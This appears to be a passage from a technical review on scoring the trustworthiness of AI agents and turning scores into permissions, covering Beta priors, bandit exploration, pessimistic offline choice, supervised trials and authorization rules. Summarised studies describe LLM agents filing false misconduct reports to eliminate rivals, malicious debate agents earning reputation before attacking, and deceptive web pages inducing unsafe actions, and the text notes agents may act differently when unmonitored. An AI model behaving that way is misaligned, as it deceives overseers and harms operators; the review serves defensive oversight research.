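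Operators often know something about a newcomer even when it has no record, such as who developed it or which model it runs. Burnett, Norman and Sycara, in *Bootstrapping Trust Evaluations through Stereotypes* (2010), describe a way to use such information, designed for teams whose members change so often that many partners have no shared history. An agent learns from its past partners how visible features relate to trustworthiness, then uses a stranger's features to predict how trustworthy it is. This prediction serves as the stranger's base rate and matters less as direct experience accumulates.

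A prior needs a strength as well as an average, and the spread within the group can supply it. A Beta prior with mean m and a total of w imaginary tasks has variance m(1 − m)/(w + 1), so an operator who knows the variance v among similar agents can set

w = m(1 − m)/v − 1

Suppose a developer's earlier agents had an average reliability of 0.90. If the standard deviation of their reliabilities was 0.05, w is 35, and the prior has 31.5 imaginary successes and 3.5 imaginary failures. If the standard deviation was 0.15, w is only 3. The table compares these priors with the uniform prior and with a prior from a weaker group.

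| Prior | Starting score, k = 2 | Flawless tasks needed to reach 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 58 |
| Group mean 0.90, standard deviation 0.15 | 0.60 | 25 |
| Group mean 0.90, standard deviation 0.05 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Group mean 0.60, standard deviation 0.10 | 0.40 | 281 |

A prior based on the consistent group gives a newcomer a high starting score, but the last part of the score's rise is slower than under a uniform prior. Agents in this group cluster around 0.90, so one of them is unlikely to exceed 0.95, and only a long record can show that it does. The more varied group contains many nearly perfect agents and a few poor ones, so a short flawless record is enough to show that a newcomer is one of the nearly perfect ones.

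A borrowed prior can therefore let a newcomer do low-risk work immediately, which a uniform prior with k = 2 never does. But it puts good agents from poor groups at a disadvantage. A nearly perfect agent from the weakest group needs almost five times as many flawless tasks as it would under a uniform prior. The method also depends on features that are hard to fake. If agents can claim any developer, poor agents will claim the one with the best record.

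### An optimistic prior for reports of misconduct

Whether a trust score should treat newcomers cautiously depends on what the score controls. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated language-model agents competing as social media marketers, chatbot services and fishing companies. The agents could report each other for breaking the rules, and a violation could get an agent removed. Half the agents were bad actors, and in many settings they filed false reports to eliminate competitors.

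In a mechanism called RepVote, each agent has a reputation for the accuracy of its reports, which is separate from its general conduct. The reputation is the posterior mean under a Beta(2, 1) prior:

reputation = (2 + valid reports) / (3 + valid reports + false reports)

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. When it reports another agent, the system adds its reputation to the other agent's suspicion score. A small language model checks the accusation once that score reaches 2/3, so a newcomer's first report is enough to trigger a check. If the report is false, the newcomer's reputation falls to 1/2, and its next report can trigger a check only if the target is already under some suspicion. A valid first report would have raised its reputation to 3/4.

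The optimistic prior makes sense here because a check uses few resources, while ignoring an honest newcomer could leave a violator in place. A lower-bound score with k = 2 would give each newcomer a weight of 0.20, so the system would need reports from four newcomers before it checked anything. Reputation affects only whether a check happens, and the verifier then decides on removal.

Under RepVote, an agent that files one valid report for every two false ones settles at a reputation of 1/3 and keeps some influence indefinitely. Subtracting a margin for uncertainty would not fix this, because the agent's lower-bound score would rise towards the same 1/3 as its record grew. Ye and Steinhardt's improved version, EscRepVote, penalises each false report more than the one before. With a penalty factor of 3, the first false report counts as three, the second as six and the third as nine. A newcomer's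 reputation falls from 2/3 to 1/3 after one false report and to 1/6 after two. After 10 valid and 10 false reports, an agent has a reputation of 0.52 under RepVote and 0.07 under EscRepVote.

EscRepVote separated violators from rule-abiding agents better than RepVote in 10 of the 12 combinations of environment and type of bad actor. It gives a false report more weight the later it comes, so its counts no longer describe a posterior over a fixed reliability and instead work as a deterrent. The experiment therefore supports punishing repeated abuse, but it did not test whether to penalise a short record.

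### Promotion in SAFEFLOW

*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) applies Beta reputation directly to the authority of language-model agents. The framework controls which information the parts of an agent system may see and act on. It assigns a numerical level to every piece of information and to every user, decision-making model and external tool, with lower numbers for more trusted entities. An entity cannot see information with a lower level than its own. It may read information with a higher level but must not act on it until a verifier approves.

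In SAFEFLOW, an entity that mishandles information loses access to information at that level immediately, but gaining access takes longer. SAFEFLOW starts from a uniform prior and treats each of the entity's 100 most recent operations as a success or a violation. If the posterior mean exceeds a threshold (Li and colleagues give 0.98 as an example), a verifier can raise the entity's trust by one level.

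If every operation has a weight of 1, a flawless record reaches a mean of exactly 0.98 after 48 operations and exceeds it after 49. After 49, there is still a 36% chance that the entity's true compliance rate is below 0.98. With k = 2, the lower-bound score is only 0.94 after 49 flawless operations and 0.971 after 100. Reaching 0.98 takes 148, so no entity could be promoted under a lower-bound rule with the same threshold and window.

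Under the mean rule, an entity can also qualify with one violation in its last 100 operations, because its mean of 0.9804 is just high enough. Two violations lower the mean to 0.971, which is too low. An entity with a compliance rate of only 0.95 has an 8% chance of completing its first 49 operations without a violation and qualifying at the first opportunity.

In the full design, operations do not all have a weight of 1. Each counts as

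weight = c × e^(−λ × information level)

so handling sensitive information properly earns more trust than handling public information. The experimental settings specify the uniform prior and the 100-operation window but give no values for c or λ, which are essential to the result. A flawless entity qualifies only when its operations have a total weight above 48. With a weight of 2 each, 25 operations are enough. With 0.5 each, it needs 97, and with a weight of 0.48 or less, even a full window of flawless operations falls short.

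Li and colleagues' starting levels could easily make promotion impossible for external tools, which start at level 3 and can see only information at level 3 or above. If c is 1 and λ is 0.5, each operation at level 3 has a weight of 0.22, so the highest mean a tool can reach in 100 operations is 0.96. With c still at 1, promotion is possible only if λ is below about 0.24.

Li and colleagues recognise that larger grants of trust need more evidence, so they lengthen the window to 150 or 200 operations for a promotion of two or more levels. However, a longer window does not by itself require a longer record. An entity with only 49 operations, all flawless, has the same mean whatever the window's length. To make larger promotions depend on more evidence, the system would have to require a full window or use a summary that accounts for the amount of evidence, such as a lower bound.

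In 332 scenarios with deceptive web pages, apps and operating-system prompts, ten models took unsafe actions 56–79% of the time without the SAFEFLOW framework and never with it. These results cover the whole framework, including the verifier that inspects information before an entity acts on it, so they are not separate evidence that the promotion rule identifies trustworthy entities.

### Reputation in multi-agent debate

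*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares acting on the mean with acting on a lower bound. It studies multi-agent debate, in which several language-model agents answer the same question and the system combines their answers. Reputation determines how much each answer counts. The experiments skipped the exchange of arguments so that every method combined the same initial answers.

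Each run had ten agents, three of them malicious. The tasks were 100 emotion-labelling items from GoEmotions, 100 competition problems from MATH and 100 programming tasks from HumanEval Pro. Zhang and colleagues combined four mixtures of strong and weak models, four choices of malicious agents and seven kinds of attack, for a total of 112 attack conditions per set of tasks. In some attacks, the malicious agents gave the same wrong answer, and in others they behaved well for 30 tasks to build a reputation before attacking.

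The Beta method weighted each agent by its posterior mean under a uniform prior. The TrueSkill method ranked the agents after each task, updated their estimated skills and based their weights on μ − 3σ, the lower bound used in the Xbox leaderboards. Both methods used the same quality estimates, which a small language model made after each task without seeing the correct answers. After a warm-up period, both used only the seven agents with the highest weights.

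| Average score under attack (%) | Equal votes | Beta mean | TrueSkill, μ − 3σ | MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions, exact match | 10.71 | 19.59 | 17.79 | 21.16 |
| GoEmotions, partial credit (F1) | 27.89 | 34.87 | 33.61 | 33.94 |
| MATH | 43.75 | 54.37 | 48.56 | 61.95 |
| HumanEval Pro | 51.75 | 73.87 | 71.01 | 78.15 |

Both reputation methods did much better than equal votes under attack. Without an attack, reputation was less useful. On MATH, equal votes scored 59.25%, compared with 55.25% for the Beta mean and 51.75% for TrueSkill.

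Under attack, the Beta mean beat the TrueSkill lower bound on all four measures, by 1.3 to 5.8 percentage points. TrueSkill also selected malicious answers more often. On HumanEval Pro, its selected group included at least one malicious answer in 57.5% of attacked tasks, compared with 33.2% for the Beta method. The gap between the methods was widest when the three malicious agents ran the strongest models and attacked only after building a reputation. In one such test with a mix of strong and weak models, TrueSkill scored 51% and the Beta mean scored 75%.

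These results do not suggest that accounting for uncertainty helped, but they are only weak evidence that it did harm, because the two methods differ in other ways. TrueSkill uses only the agents' finishing order, not the gaps between their quality estimates. It also converts ratings into weights exponentially, so an agent ten points ahead of another gets eleven times its weight. Under the Beta method, an agent with a mean of 0.9 gets only 1.5 times the weight of one with 0.6. A malicious agent that has built up a high rating therefore has far more influence under the exponential rule.

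The experiment was also unlikely to show a benefit from the lower bound. All ten agents answered every task, so their uncertainties should have shrunk at roughly the same rate. Subtracting 3σ then lowers every rating by a similar amount, and most of the penalty cancels out because the weights depend only on the differences between ratings.

MiniRep instead builds in caution through a sceptical prior. Its long-term record of an agent's quality starts at 0.30 with the weight of 12 imaginary tasks, so ten perfect answers raise it only to 0.62, compared with 0.92 under a uniform prior. It also has defences that the other methods lack: it assesses answers individually before combining them, lowers an agent's recent-quality record faster after bad work than it raises it after good work, and limits the combined influence of agents that run the same model.

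The prior probably contributed little to MiniRep's results, since every agent started with the same one. The check on current answers more likely explains MiniRep's lead on MATH, because it can reduce an agent's influence as soon as that agent submits a bad answer, even if its record is excellent. An experiment testing either form of caution towards newcomers would have to include agents that join partway through, when the others already have long records.

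## Bandit methods and the problem of never trying a new agent

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs and sees only the payoff of the chosen option. The name comes from slot machines, which are also called one-armed bandits. Choosing among agents has the same structure, because an operator learns how reliable an agent is only by giving it work.

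Researchers compare rules for making such choices by their regret, which is the success a rule gives up by not always choosing the best option. After T tasks,

regret = sum over the T tasks of (reliability of the best agent − reliability of the chosen agent)

Regret depends on true reliabilities, so a lucky success by a poor agent does not reduce it. An operator who doesn't know the reliabilities can't calculate regret, but it is useful in proofs and simulations. Regret grows in proportion to the number of tasks, T, if a rule keeps choosing the wrong agent, while regret per task falls towards zero if the rule learns which agent is best.

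### An established agent and a newcomer

Suppose the shop also uses agents to answer product questions and must send each question to one of two agents. The established agent has succeeded in 80 of 100 tasks, and its true reliability is 0.80. The newcomer has no record. Its true reliability is 0.95, but the shop does not know this.

With k = 2, the established agent has a lower-bound score of 0.71 and the newcomer has 0. A shop that always uses the agent with the higher score gives every question to the established agent. That agent's score moves towards 0.80 as its record grows, while the newcomer's stays at 0 because it gets no work. Over 1,000 questions, the shop can expect about 150 more failures than if it had used the newcomer throughout.

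An upper confidence bound (UCB) rule adds the margin for uncertainty instead of subtracting it, and picks the agent with the highest total. With the same k, the established agent scores 0.87 and the newcomer scores 1.08, so the rule picks the newcomer. A reliability can't exceed 1, but a score above 1 is fine for ranking agents.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, draws one value at random from each agent's posterior and picks the agent with the highest draw. The newcomer's posterior is uniform, so if the established agent's draw is x, the newcomer's draw exceeds it with probability 1 − x. The established agent's draw averages 0.794, so the newcomer gets the first question about 21% of the time.

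| Rule | Established agent | Newcomer with no record | Newcomer after one success | Newcomer after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-bound score, k = 2 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Posterior mean | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| UCB, k = 2 | 0.87 | 1.08 | 1.14 | 0.80 |
| Chance that Thompson sampling picks the newcomer | – | 21% | 37% | 4% |

Thompson sampling shifts work gradually. After five straight successes, the newcomer has a 74% chance of getting the next question, and after ten it has a 91% chance.

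UCB with a fixed k can still abandon a good agent. If the newcomer fails its first task, which has a 5% chance of happening, its UCB drops below the established agent's. It gets another chance only when the established agent's UCB has fallen to about 0.805, which takes roughly 28,000 tasks at a success rate of 80%. UCB1, a standard version of the rule, avoids this with a bonus that grows over time:

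success rate + c × √( ln t / n )

where t is the number of tasks so far, n is the number that went to this agent, and c sets the size of the bonus. With c = 1, the newcomer scores about 2.1 after its failure and the established agent about 1.0, so the newcomer gets another task immediately.

### How a wrong estimate survives

A shop that underestimates an agent stops using it and so collects no evidence to correct the estimate. If it overestimates an agent, it discovers the error by using the agent. Any rule that gives work only to the agent with the best current score has this problem, even if the score is the posterior mean.

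The uncertainty penalty makes the problem worse. Suppose the newcomer has a prior borrowed from its developer's earlier agents, with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Its lower bound is 0.60 and the established agent's is 0.71, so a shop that ranks agents by lower bound never tries the newcomer. The shop would try it at once if it ranked them by mean, since the established agent's mean is only 0.79.

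Testing every agent once is not enough to prevent lock-in. Suppose a shop tries two agents once each, one with a reliability of 0.6 and the other 0.5, and then always uses the one with the higher success rate. There is a 20% chance that the better agent fails its first task and the other succeeds. The better agent's success rate is then 0, while the other's will always stay above 0, so the shop never tries the better agent again. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this kind of lock-in can make regret grow in proportion to the number of tasks, however many agents there are.

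They also tested whether language models avoid lock-in without a formula. In each of 50 rounds, a model gave an arithmetic question to one of two peers, one of which was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. The prompt listed each peer's record and included a warning that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored. Across 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to choose one peer almost every time, often the worse one. UCB1 usually explored both and then favoured the better peer.

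With peers this similar, committing early does little harm. Choosing the worse peer in every round loses only five correct answers on average, and even 25 tries of each would rank them wrongly about one time in five. The evidence is stronger in another setting, where Qwen often gave nearly all its questions to a peer that was right 10% of the time when the other was right 50% of the time. GPT-5 explored more than the other two models. It dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

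A further test with Qwen separated knowing a good rule from following it. One peer was right 60% of the time and the other 40%, and a run counted as locked in if Qwen mostly chose the worse peer in the final ten rounds.

| How Qwen chose | Runs locked in to the worse peer |
|---|---|
| From the records alone | 50% |
| With the UCB formula in the prompt | 23.3% |
| With UCB scores from an external calculator | 0% |
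| UCB1 chose directly | 0% |

When Qwen was given only the records, it ended up with the worse peer as often as if it had chosen between the peers at random at the start. An operator who wants agents to explore should therefore calculate the scores outside the model.

The same problem appeared when several agents consulted each other. On difficult science questions, a GPT-5 agent chose a much smaller Qwen model in 294 of 297 interactions. When ten agents each held different documents, choosing peers by prompt alone produced more regret than choosing them at random. Choi and colleagues' method, MACE, adds a UCB bonus based on features of the situation, such as how much a peer's answer differs from the agent's own. The bonus can therefore be large even for a peer with a long record, if that peer is untested in situations like the current one. MACE had less regret than random choice, and kept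 this advantage after the researchers stopped updating what it had learned.

### What a trial is worth

Exploring can reduce successes at first, because most newcomers may be worse than the agent they replace. Suppose the shop knows that the established agent's reliability is 0.80 and holds a uniform prior over the newcomer's reliability. It gives the newcomer ten questions and then uses whichever agent has the higher mean. Since the newcomer's prior mean is 0.50, the trial yields on average 10 × (0.80 − 0.50), or 3, fewer successes than the established agent would have had on the same questions.

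The trial helps only if it changes the shop's choice. Under a uniform prior, each total from 0 to 10 successes is equally likely, with probability 1/11. Nine successes give the newcomer a mean of 0.833 and ten give it 0.917, while eight or fewer leave it below 0.80. The average gain on each later question is therefore

(0.033 + 0.117) / 11 = 0.0136

so the trial pays for itself after 220 more questions. The actual newcomer, with its reliability of 0.95, has a 91% chance of passing. A trial of three questions or fewer would be worth nothing by itself, since even a perfect result would not raise the newcomer's mean above 0.80.

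A shop that will close next week should stay with the established agent, while one that expects thousands of questions should run the trial. The calculation also depends on the shop's prior. If the shop expects most newcomers to be good, the trial does less harm and succeeds more often.

### Choosing from a fixed log

Subtracting a margin makes more sense when the operator has to choose from existing records and can't run further trials. Suppose a shop must sign a one-year contract with one agent from a marketplace. One candidate has succeeded in 180 of 200 tasks and has a reliability of 0.90. A hundred other candidates have each attempted ten tasks and have a reliability of 0.60.

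There is a 45% chance that at least one of the weak agents has a perfect record. Under a uniform prior, that agent's mean would be 0.917, above the good agent's 0.896, so a shop that chose by the mean would pick the weak agent. A shop that chose by the lower bound would pick the good agent, which scores 0.85 to the weak agent's 0.76. An accurate prior would also prevent the mistake, but the lower bound doesn't require one.

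Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, show how badly choosing the option with the highest average reward can perform. In their example, the best option always gives a reward of 0.5, and each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. An option that was tried once and happened to give 1 therefore has a perfect average. They prove that choosing the highest average can lose almost 0.3 per decision, on a scale from 0 to 1, even if about 91% of a log with 500 or more entries concerns the best option.

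Their lower-bound rule subtracts a margin that depends on the number of entries n for an option and the number of options K:

margin = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) )

where δ is the permitted chance that any of the margins is too small. With 101 agents and δ = 5%, the margin is 0.14 for the agent with 200 tasks and 0.64 for those with ten. An untried option gets an average of 0 and a margin of 1, so it comes last.

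The proof that this works is short. If the margins are wide enough for every agent, then

reliability of the chosen agent ≥ its success rate − its margin

≥ the best agent's success rate − the best agent's margin

≥ the best agent's reliability − 2 × the best agent's margin

The second line holds because the rule picks the agent with the highest lower bound. The shop therefore loses at most twice the best agent's margin, however poor the other agents' records are. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that choosing by the average needs good records for every option, while choosing by the lower bound can compete with any single option that has a good record.

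A similar guarantee applies when the operator cares about more than the average outcome. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) estimates the whole distribution of outcomes, scores it with a measure that can give more weight to bad outcomes, and subtracts a margin from that score. The possible loss again depends on how well the log covers the best choice.

If the previous operator gave the best agent more than half of the tasks in the log, choosing the most-used agent can work far better than choosing by lower bound. For example, if each of 100 tasks has an 80% chance of going to the best agent, the chance that it isn't the most used is at most about two in ten billion. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of their margin is optimal both for logs like this and for more mixed ones. However, they show that a lower-bound rule is close to optimal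 for both kinds of log when there are at least two kinds of situation, each with its own best choice.

The lower bound succeeds partly because it relies on the choices of whoever produced the log. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about an example in which the best option also has the most data. In the question-answering shop, the log has no entries for the best agent, so the rule cannot use the log to identify it.

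### Why pessimism is not always optimal

The most important qualification comes from Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*. They study rules that score an option as

average + a / √n

where a negative value of a gives a lower bound, a positive one gives an upper bound, and zero gives the plain average. As long as a is not too large in either direction, all these rules have nearly the same worst-case regret. The least-tried option limits how well any rule can do in the worst case, because the log contains too little information to show whether it is good or bad.

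Which rule does better depends on the log. Choosing the agent with the highest lower bound works well when at least one good agent has a long record, while choosing by the upper bound works well when every poor agent has a long record, because an agent with a short record is then probably better. For example, if two agents have failed half their tasks over thousands of attempts and the only other agent is untested, the untested agent may well be the better choice.

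Xiao and colleagues argue that logs that favour the lower bound are more common. Suppose there are ten agents and a random five of them have long records. There are 252 possible sets of five, and the upper bound has the better regret guarantee for at most one of them, the set of the five worst agents. With two agents, one of which has a long record, neither rule has the advantage. Their simulation results were consistent with this, but the argument depends on chance determining which agents have long records. If an operator's earlier choices kept good newcomers out, its log would be less favourable to the lower bound.

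They also show that no rule can be close to the best possible on every log. They justify pessimism by a different standard, which compares a rule's regret with the difficulty of estimating the best option's value. By this standard, the lower bound is nearly optimal, while the upper bound and the plain average can do much worse. An operator who adopts this standard accepts that a rule may miss a good agent when the log contains little data about it.

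### From a log to continued use

Most operators have some records and will collect more, so their situation falls between a fixed log and a fresh start. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, conclude that the lower bound suits short deployments and UCB suits long ones. UCB eventually approaches the best option's performance at nearly the fastest possible rate, but it explores too much at first when a log already identifies a good option. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari propose an algorithm that moves between the lower bound and UCB.

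*Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (2026) extends the idea to options that share features, so that trying one provides information about others. With high probability, its algorithm performs close to both the pessimistic choice from the log and the optimistic learner. For the shop, a shared feature might be the underlying model, so results from one agent would help estimate the performance of another that runs the same model.

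These results concern total success, and regret counts every failure equally. An algorithm can have low regret and still make a serious mistake while it explores. An operator who cannot accept such mistakes needs a separate limit on what the algorithm may try.

### One bound for safety and another for learning

Some algorithms use the lower bound to decide which actions are safe and the upper bound, or the width of the interval, to decide which of those actions to try. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from settings the operator already knows are safe. It assumes that similar settings have similar results, so it can calculate lower bounds for untried settings. It tests only settings whose lower bound is above the safety limit, choosing uncertain ones that might be the best or might show that further settings are safe.

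A cap on refunds could work in the same way. Suppose an agent has handled all 100 of its $20 refunds acceptably, which gives it a lower-bound score of 0.971 with k = 2. Suppose also that its reliability drops by at most 0.01 for every extra $10. At a threshold of 0.95, the shop can raise the cap by about $20, collect results near the new cap, and then consider raising it again. The method fails if reliability can drop suddenly, for example because refunds above $30 follow a policy that the agent has never seen.

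SafeOpt needs a known safe setting to start from, so it cannot start with an agent the operator knows nothing about. Wu and colleagues described conservative bandits in 2016, which allow some failures but limit their total. The operator names a baseline, such as an established agent, and requires total performance to stay above a fixed share of what the baseline would have achieved. The operator then uses a UCB rule to pick an agent for each task, but gives the task to the baseline if lower bounds show that the chosen agent could bring total performance below that share.

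In the question-answering shop, suppose the established agent's reliability is known to be 0.80 and the shop will accept a loss of at most 5% of its expected successes, so it needs an average of at least 0.76 expected successes per task. Each task the established agent does adds 0.04 to the reserve, while a task given to a newcomer with a lower bound of 0 might use up 0.76. The newcomer can therefore have its first task after the established agent has done 19.

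If the newcomer succeeds, its lower bound rises and each later task uses less of the reserve. After ten straight successes, its lower bound is 0.763, high enough that further tasks no longer reduce the reserve. Thirty tasks by the established agent are enough to cover the whole trial. If the newcomer keeps failing, its lower bound stays at 0 and it gets at most one task in twenty. A lower bound can therefore limit the losses from exploration without ruling exploration out, but the limit is only as reliable as the bound.

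*Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB* (Tsai and Tran, 2026) shows that a method described as "conservative" may not penalize uncertainty. Its router sends each query to one of 11 language models. It normally adds a UCB bonus to each model's predicted reward, which combines answer quality with cost. When a separate part of the network predicts that exploring will not help, the router uses a "conservative fallback", the model with the highest predicted reward. This drops the bonus but subtracts nothing for uncertainty, so the fallback can still be a little-tested model whose predicted reward is too high.

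In a simulation on 36,497 queries, the router's average reward was about 0.60, compared with 0.52 for always using the cheapest model and 0.32 for choosing at random. The router cost about a third as much as always choosing the model with the best answer. These results support the router as a whole, but Tsai and Tran did not test the fallback separately or compare it with a lower bound.

### Trials for new agents

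The simplest way to prevent lock-in is to let new agents work under supervision before they are trusted to act without approval. A new agent can prepare refunds that a person checks before any money moves. It may pay out refunds alone once its lower-bound score is high enough, while a UCB rule or Thompson sampling determines which new agents get the supervised work. Staff in the refund shop already handle any request that no agent may complete, so asking a new agent for a proposed decision first adds little work.

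A short supervised trial can change which agent the shop prefers. After eight straight successes, the newcomer's lower-bound score passes the 0.71 of the agent with 80 successes in 100 tasks. An agent with a reliability of 0.95 has a 66% chance of succeeding on all of its first eight tasks, while one with a reliability of 0.60 has a 1.7% chance. Reaching the 0.95 threshold for working alone takes much longer, so the newcomer could become the preferred agent for supervised work well before then.

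Sandbox tasks use copies of real systems, where a mistaken refund moves no money. They let an operator collect hundreds of results quickly and include difficult cases that are rare in normal work. If a sandbox is too artificial, the operator can give a new agent real tasks with small stakes. For example, a shop might let the agent pay out at most $5 per refund and $50 in total. The evidence then comes from real customers and real policies, and mistaken refunds can't total more than $50.

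Predictions can replace some trials. In *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing*, Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) train a predictor on benchmarks or past logs and use its estimates for models that the router did not choose. In their analysis, getting estimates for three other models after each query halves the main term of the regret bound. But prediction errors add a second term, which can outweigh the benefit. Their safer version combines this method with an ordinary bandit that ignores the predictions, and in the worst case it does only slightly worse than that bandit alone. An operator could use benchmark results to decide which agents to try first, while basing each agent's authority on its observed work.

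In an open marketplace, a newcomer also has to be noticed. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose AgentRank-UC, which ranks agents by how often others use them and how well they perform. Like Google's PageRank, it gives part of the total rank to all agents regardless of their records. For the usage part of the ranking, an agent's share is at least

(1 − α) × v

where v is the agent's share under the prior and α is the weight on observed calls. A similar minimum applies to the performance part. With 1,000 agents, a uniform prior and the customary PageRank value of α = 0.85, each agent is guaranteed 0.015% of the rank. If calls followed rank exactly, a newcomer could count on about 15 of every 100,000 calls. The selection rule adds a small extra probability of exploration, but the guarantee alone might take a long time to produce a useful record.

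A minimum share for every identity also rewards providers for registering many identities. Under a uniform prior, ten copies of one agent would get ten guaranteed shares. Krishanamachari and Rajesh therefore give new identities little influence at first and increase it over several reporting periods, unless the provider has verified its identity more strongly or put down a deposit. The prior can also favour verified agents. The evidence for this design comes from proofs and simulations, so how well it would work with real providers remains unknown.

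Trials of any kind can miss rare failures. An agent that makes a disastrous mistake in one task out of a hundred has an 82% chance of completing 20 trial tasks without making one. Low-stakes trials may miss problems that occur only with large or disputed refunds, and a sandbox may leave out the angry customers and outdated records that cause errors in practice. If staff give newcomers the easiest requests, the results will be too favourable.

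Supervision can also distort the record. If a reviewer corrects a proposed refund and the system then logs the completed task as a success, the record measures the agent and the reviewer together. The system should score the agent's original proposal. Some errors are discovered only after the trial ends, and an agent may behave differently once nobody is checking its work.

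## Turning the score into permissions

Each request in the refund shop requires reading the customer's order file, sending the customer a message and making a payment. Misreading a file does little harm, a wrong message annoys a customer, and a wrong payment loses money. The shop can let a new agent take over these steps one at a time as the agent's score rises, up to the maximum authority the shop declared in advance.

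### Thresholds, levels and caps

The simplest mapping gives each action its own threshold. Under the worst-case rule, the shop permits an action when the lower-bound score is at least L/(L + G), where L is the loss from a mistake and G is the gain from a success. The threshold is 0.50 for reading a file if the loss equals the gain, 0.80 for sending a message if the loss is 4 times the gain, and 0.95 for making a payment if the loss is 19 times the gain.

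Until the agent qualifies for a step, it proposes what to do and a staff member checks the proposal. Staff judge how the agent handles the whole request, so its record grows even while it can't take any step alone. The table shows the results for one agent that succeeds at its first 58 requests, fails the next and then succeeds at 35 more.

| Record | Score, k = 2 | Read a file (0.50) | Send a message (0.80) | Make a payment (0.95) |
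|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | With approval | With approval | With approval |
| 4 of 4 | 0.55 | Alone | With approval | With approval |
| 13 of 13 | 0.81 | Alone | Alone | With approval |
| 58 of 58 | 0.951 | Alone | Alone | Alone |
| 58 of 59 | 0.922 | Alone | Alone | With approval |
| 93 of 94 | 0.950 | Alone | Alone | Alone |

If the shop used the posterior mean with the same thresholds, the agent could read files from the start and send messages after 3 successes. The margin adds 4 requests to the wait for reading files, the mildest action, and 40 to the wait for making payments.

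The same thresholds define four ordered levels, from an agent that can do nothing alone to one that can do everything alone. Levels are easy to explain and audit because one number describes everything an agent may do. But using them means assuming that an agent fit to make payments is also fit to send messages, which is false for an agent that always refunds the right amount but writes rude messages. A shop that expects such cases should keep a separate record for each step and compare each with its own threshold.

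A spending cap changes gradually where a threshold switches a permission on or off. Suppose a wrong refund of x dollars loses x dollars and a correct one saves G, which is $2 of staff time. The worst-case rule then permits the refund when the score is at least x/(x + G). Solving for x gives

largest refund = G × score / (1 − score)

The cap is about $2.50 after 4 straight successes, $8.50 after 13 and $38 after 58. While the record is flawless, each success adds about 67 cents. The failure on the 59th request lowers the cap from $38 to $24, which still lets the agent pay small refunds while it rebuilds its record.

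A cap on each refund does not limit the total. An agent that pays 200 refunds a day at $38 each puts $7,600 at risk daily, and its mistakes tend to happen in clusters, so the shop also needs a daily limit. The formula also assumes that the agent is as reliable on a $38 refund as on a $5 one, which a record of small refunds cannot show.

### Flicker near a threshold

An agent whose score is close to a threshold can gain and lose the same permission many times. For example, one agent might repeatedly succeed at 24 tasks and fail the next. Its score first reaches 0.95 just before its 1,550th task. It then loses the payment permission at each of its next eight failures, regains it during the successes that follow, and keeps it only after about task 1,725. The agent itself doesn't change during that time, but each loss disrupts the shop because staff have to take over payments and then hand them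 back.

The usual remedy is to set the score for withdrawing a permission below the score for granting it. If the shop grants payments at 0.95 and withdraws them below 0.949, this agent no longer loses its permission after one failure, though it does after two in a row. The gap doesn't help the agent with 58 straight successes, because one failure lowers its score to 0.922.

A wide gap can let an agent with a long record of good work keep its permissions after it suddenly breaks, perhaps because its developer replaced the model. If the shop withdraws permission to make payments only when the score drops below 0.94, the agent with 1,550 tasks could fail 15 times in a row before losing it. Some designers therefore add a rule that reacts to how quickly a score falls.

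### Slow to rise, quick to fall

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, studied a rule of this kind, which they call the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy (TRAP). It combines three signals, each between 0 and 1, into a readiness score:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

Cut-offs at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 divide readiness into six levels of authority. To move up one level, an agent must keep its readiness at least 0.05 above the next cut-off for three intervals in a row. If readiness drops by more than 0.10 in a single interval, TRAP immediately lowers the agent to the level that matches its new readiness. In every other case, the agent keeps its current level.

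They ran TRAP on 100 simulated histories of 100 intervals each. Conditions worsened at interval 40 and began to recover at interval 60. They compared it with a symmetric policy that required three consecutive readings to raise or lower an agent's authority. When conditions worsened abruptly, TRAP cut the agent's authority in the same interval, and the symmetric policy did so two intervals later.

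TRAP also raised authority sooner after recovery began, taking 10.7 intervals on average compared with 17.1. These averages cover only the time to the first increase. An agent whose authority has fallen further can regain some at a lower trust score, so TRAP's deeper cuts may explain part of the advantage. TRAP was faster in 34 of the 99 histories that allow a comparison and equally fast in the other 65. It also made a larger share of its increases while trust was below 0.60 (55.5% compared with 48.0%).

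Shihab and colleagues then spread the same decline over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. The table shows how many of the 20 intervals between decline and recovery an agent spent with more authority than its readiness supported.

| Policy | Abrupt decline | Over 5 intervals | Over 10 intervals | Over 20 intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP | 0.81 | 18.92 | 18.15 | 15.89 |
| Symmetric | 9.79 | 10.12 | 10.28 | 9.85 |
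| Authority never changes | 19.85 | 19.05 | 17.89 | 15.41 |

Under gradual decline, TRAP did about as badly as a policy that never changes anyone's authority. Readiness fell by about 0.31 in total, but when the decline was spread over 10 or 20 intervals, no single drop exceeded 0.10, so TRAP never lowered anyone's level. With 5 intervals, it lowered a level in only 4 of the 100 histories. Results were less bad for the slowest decline because readiness took longer to fall below the level the agent already held.

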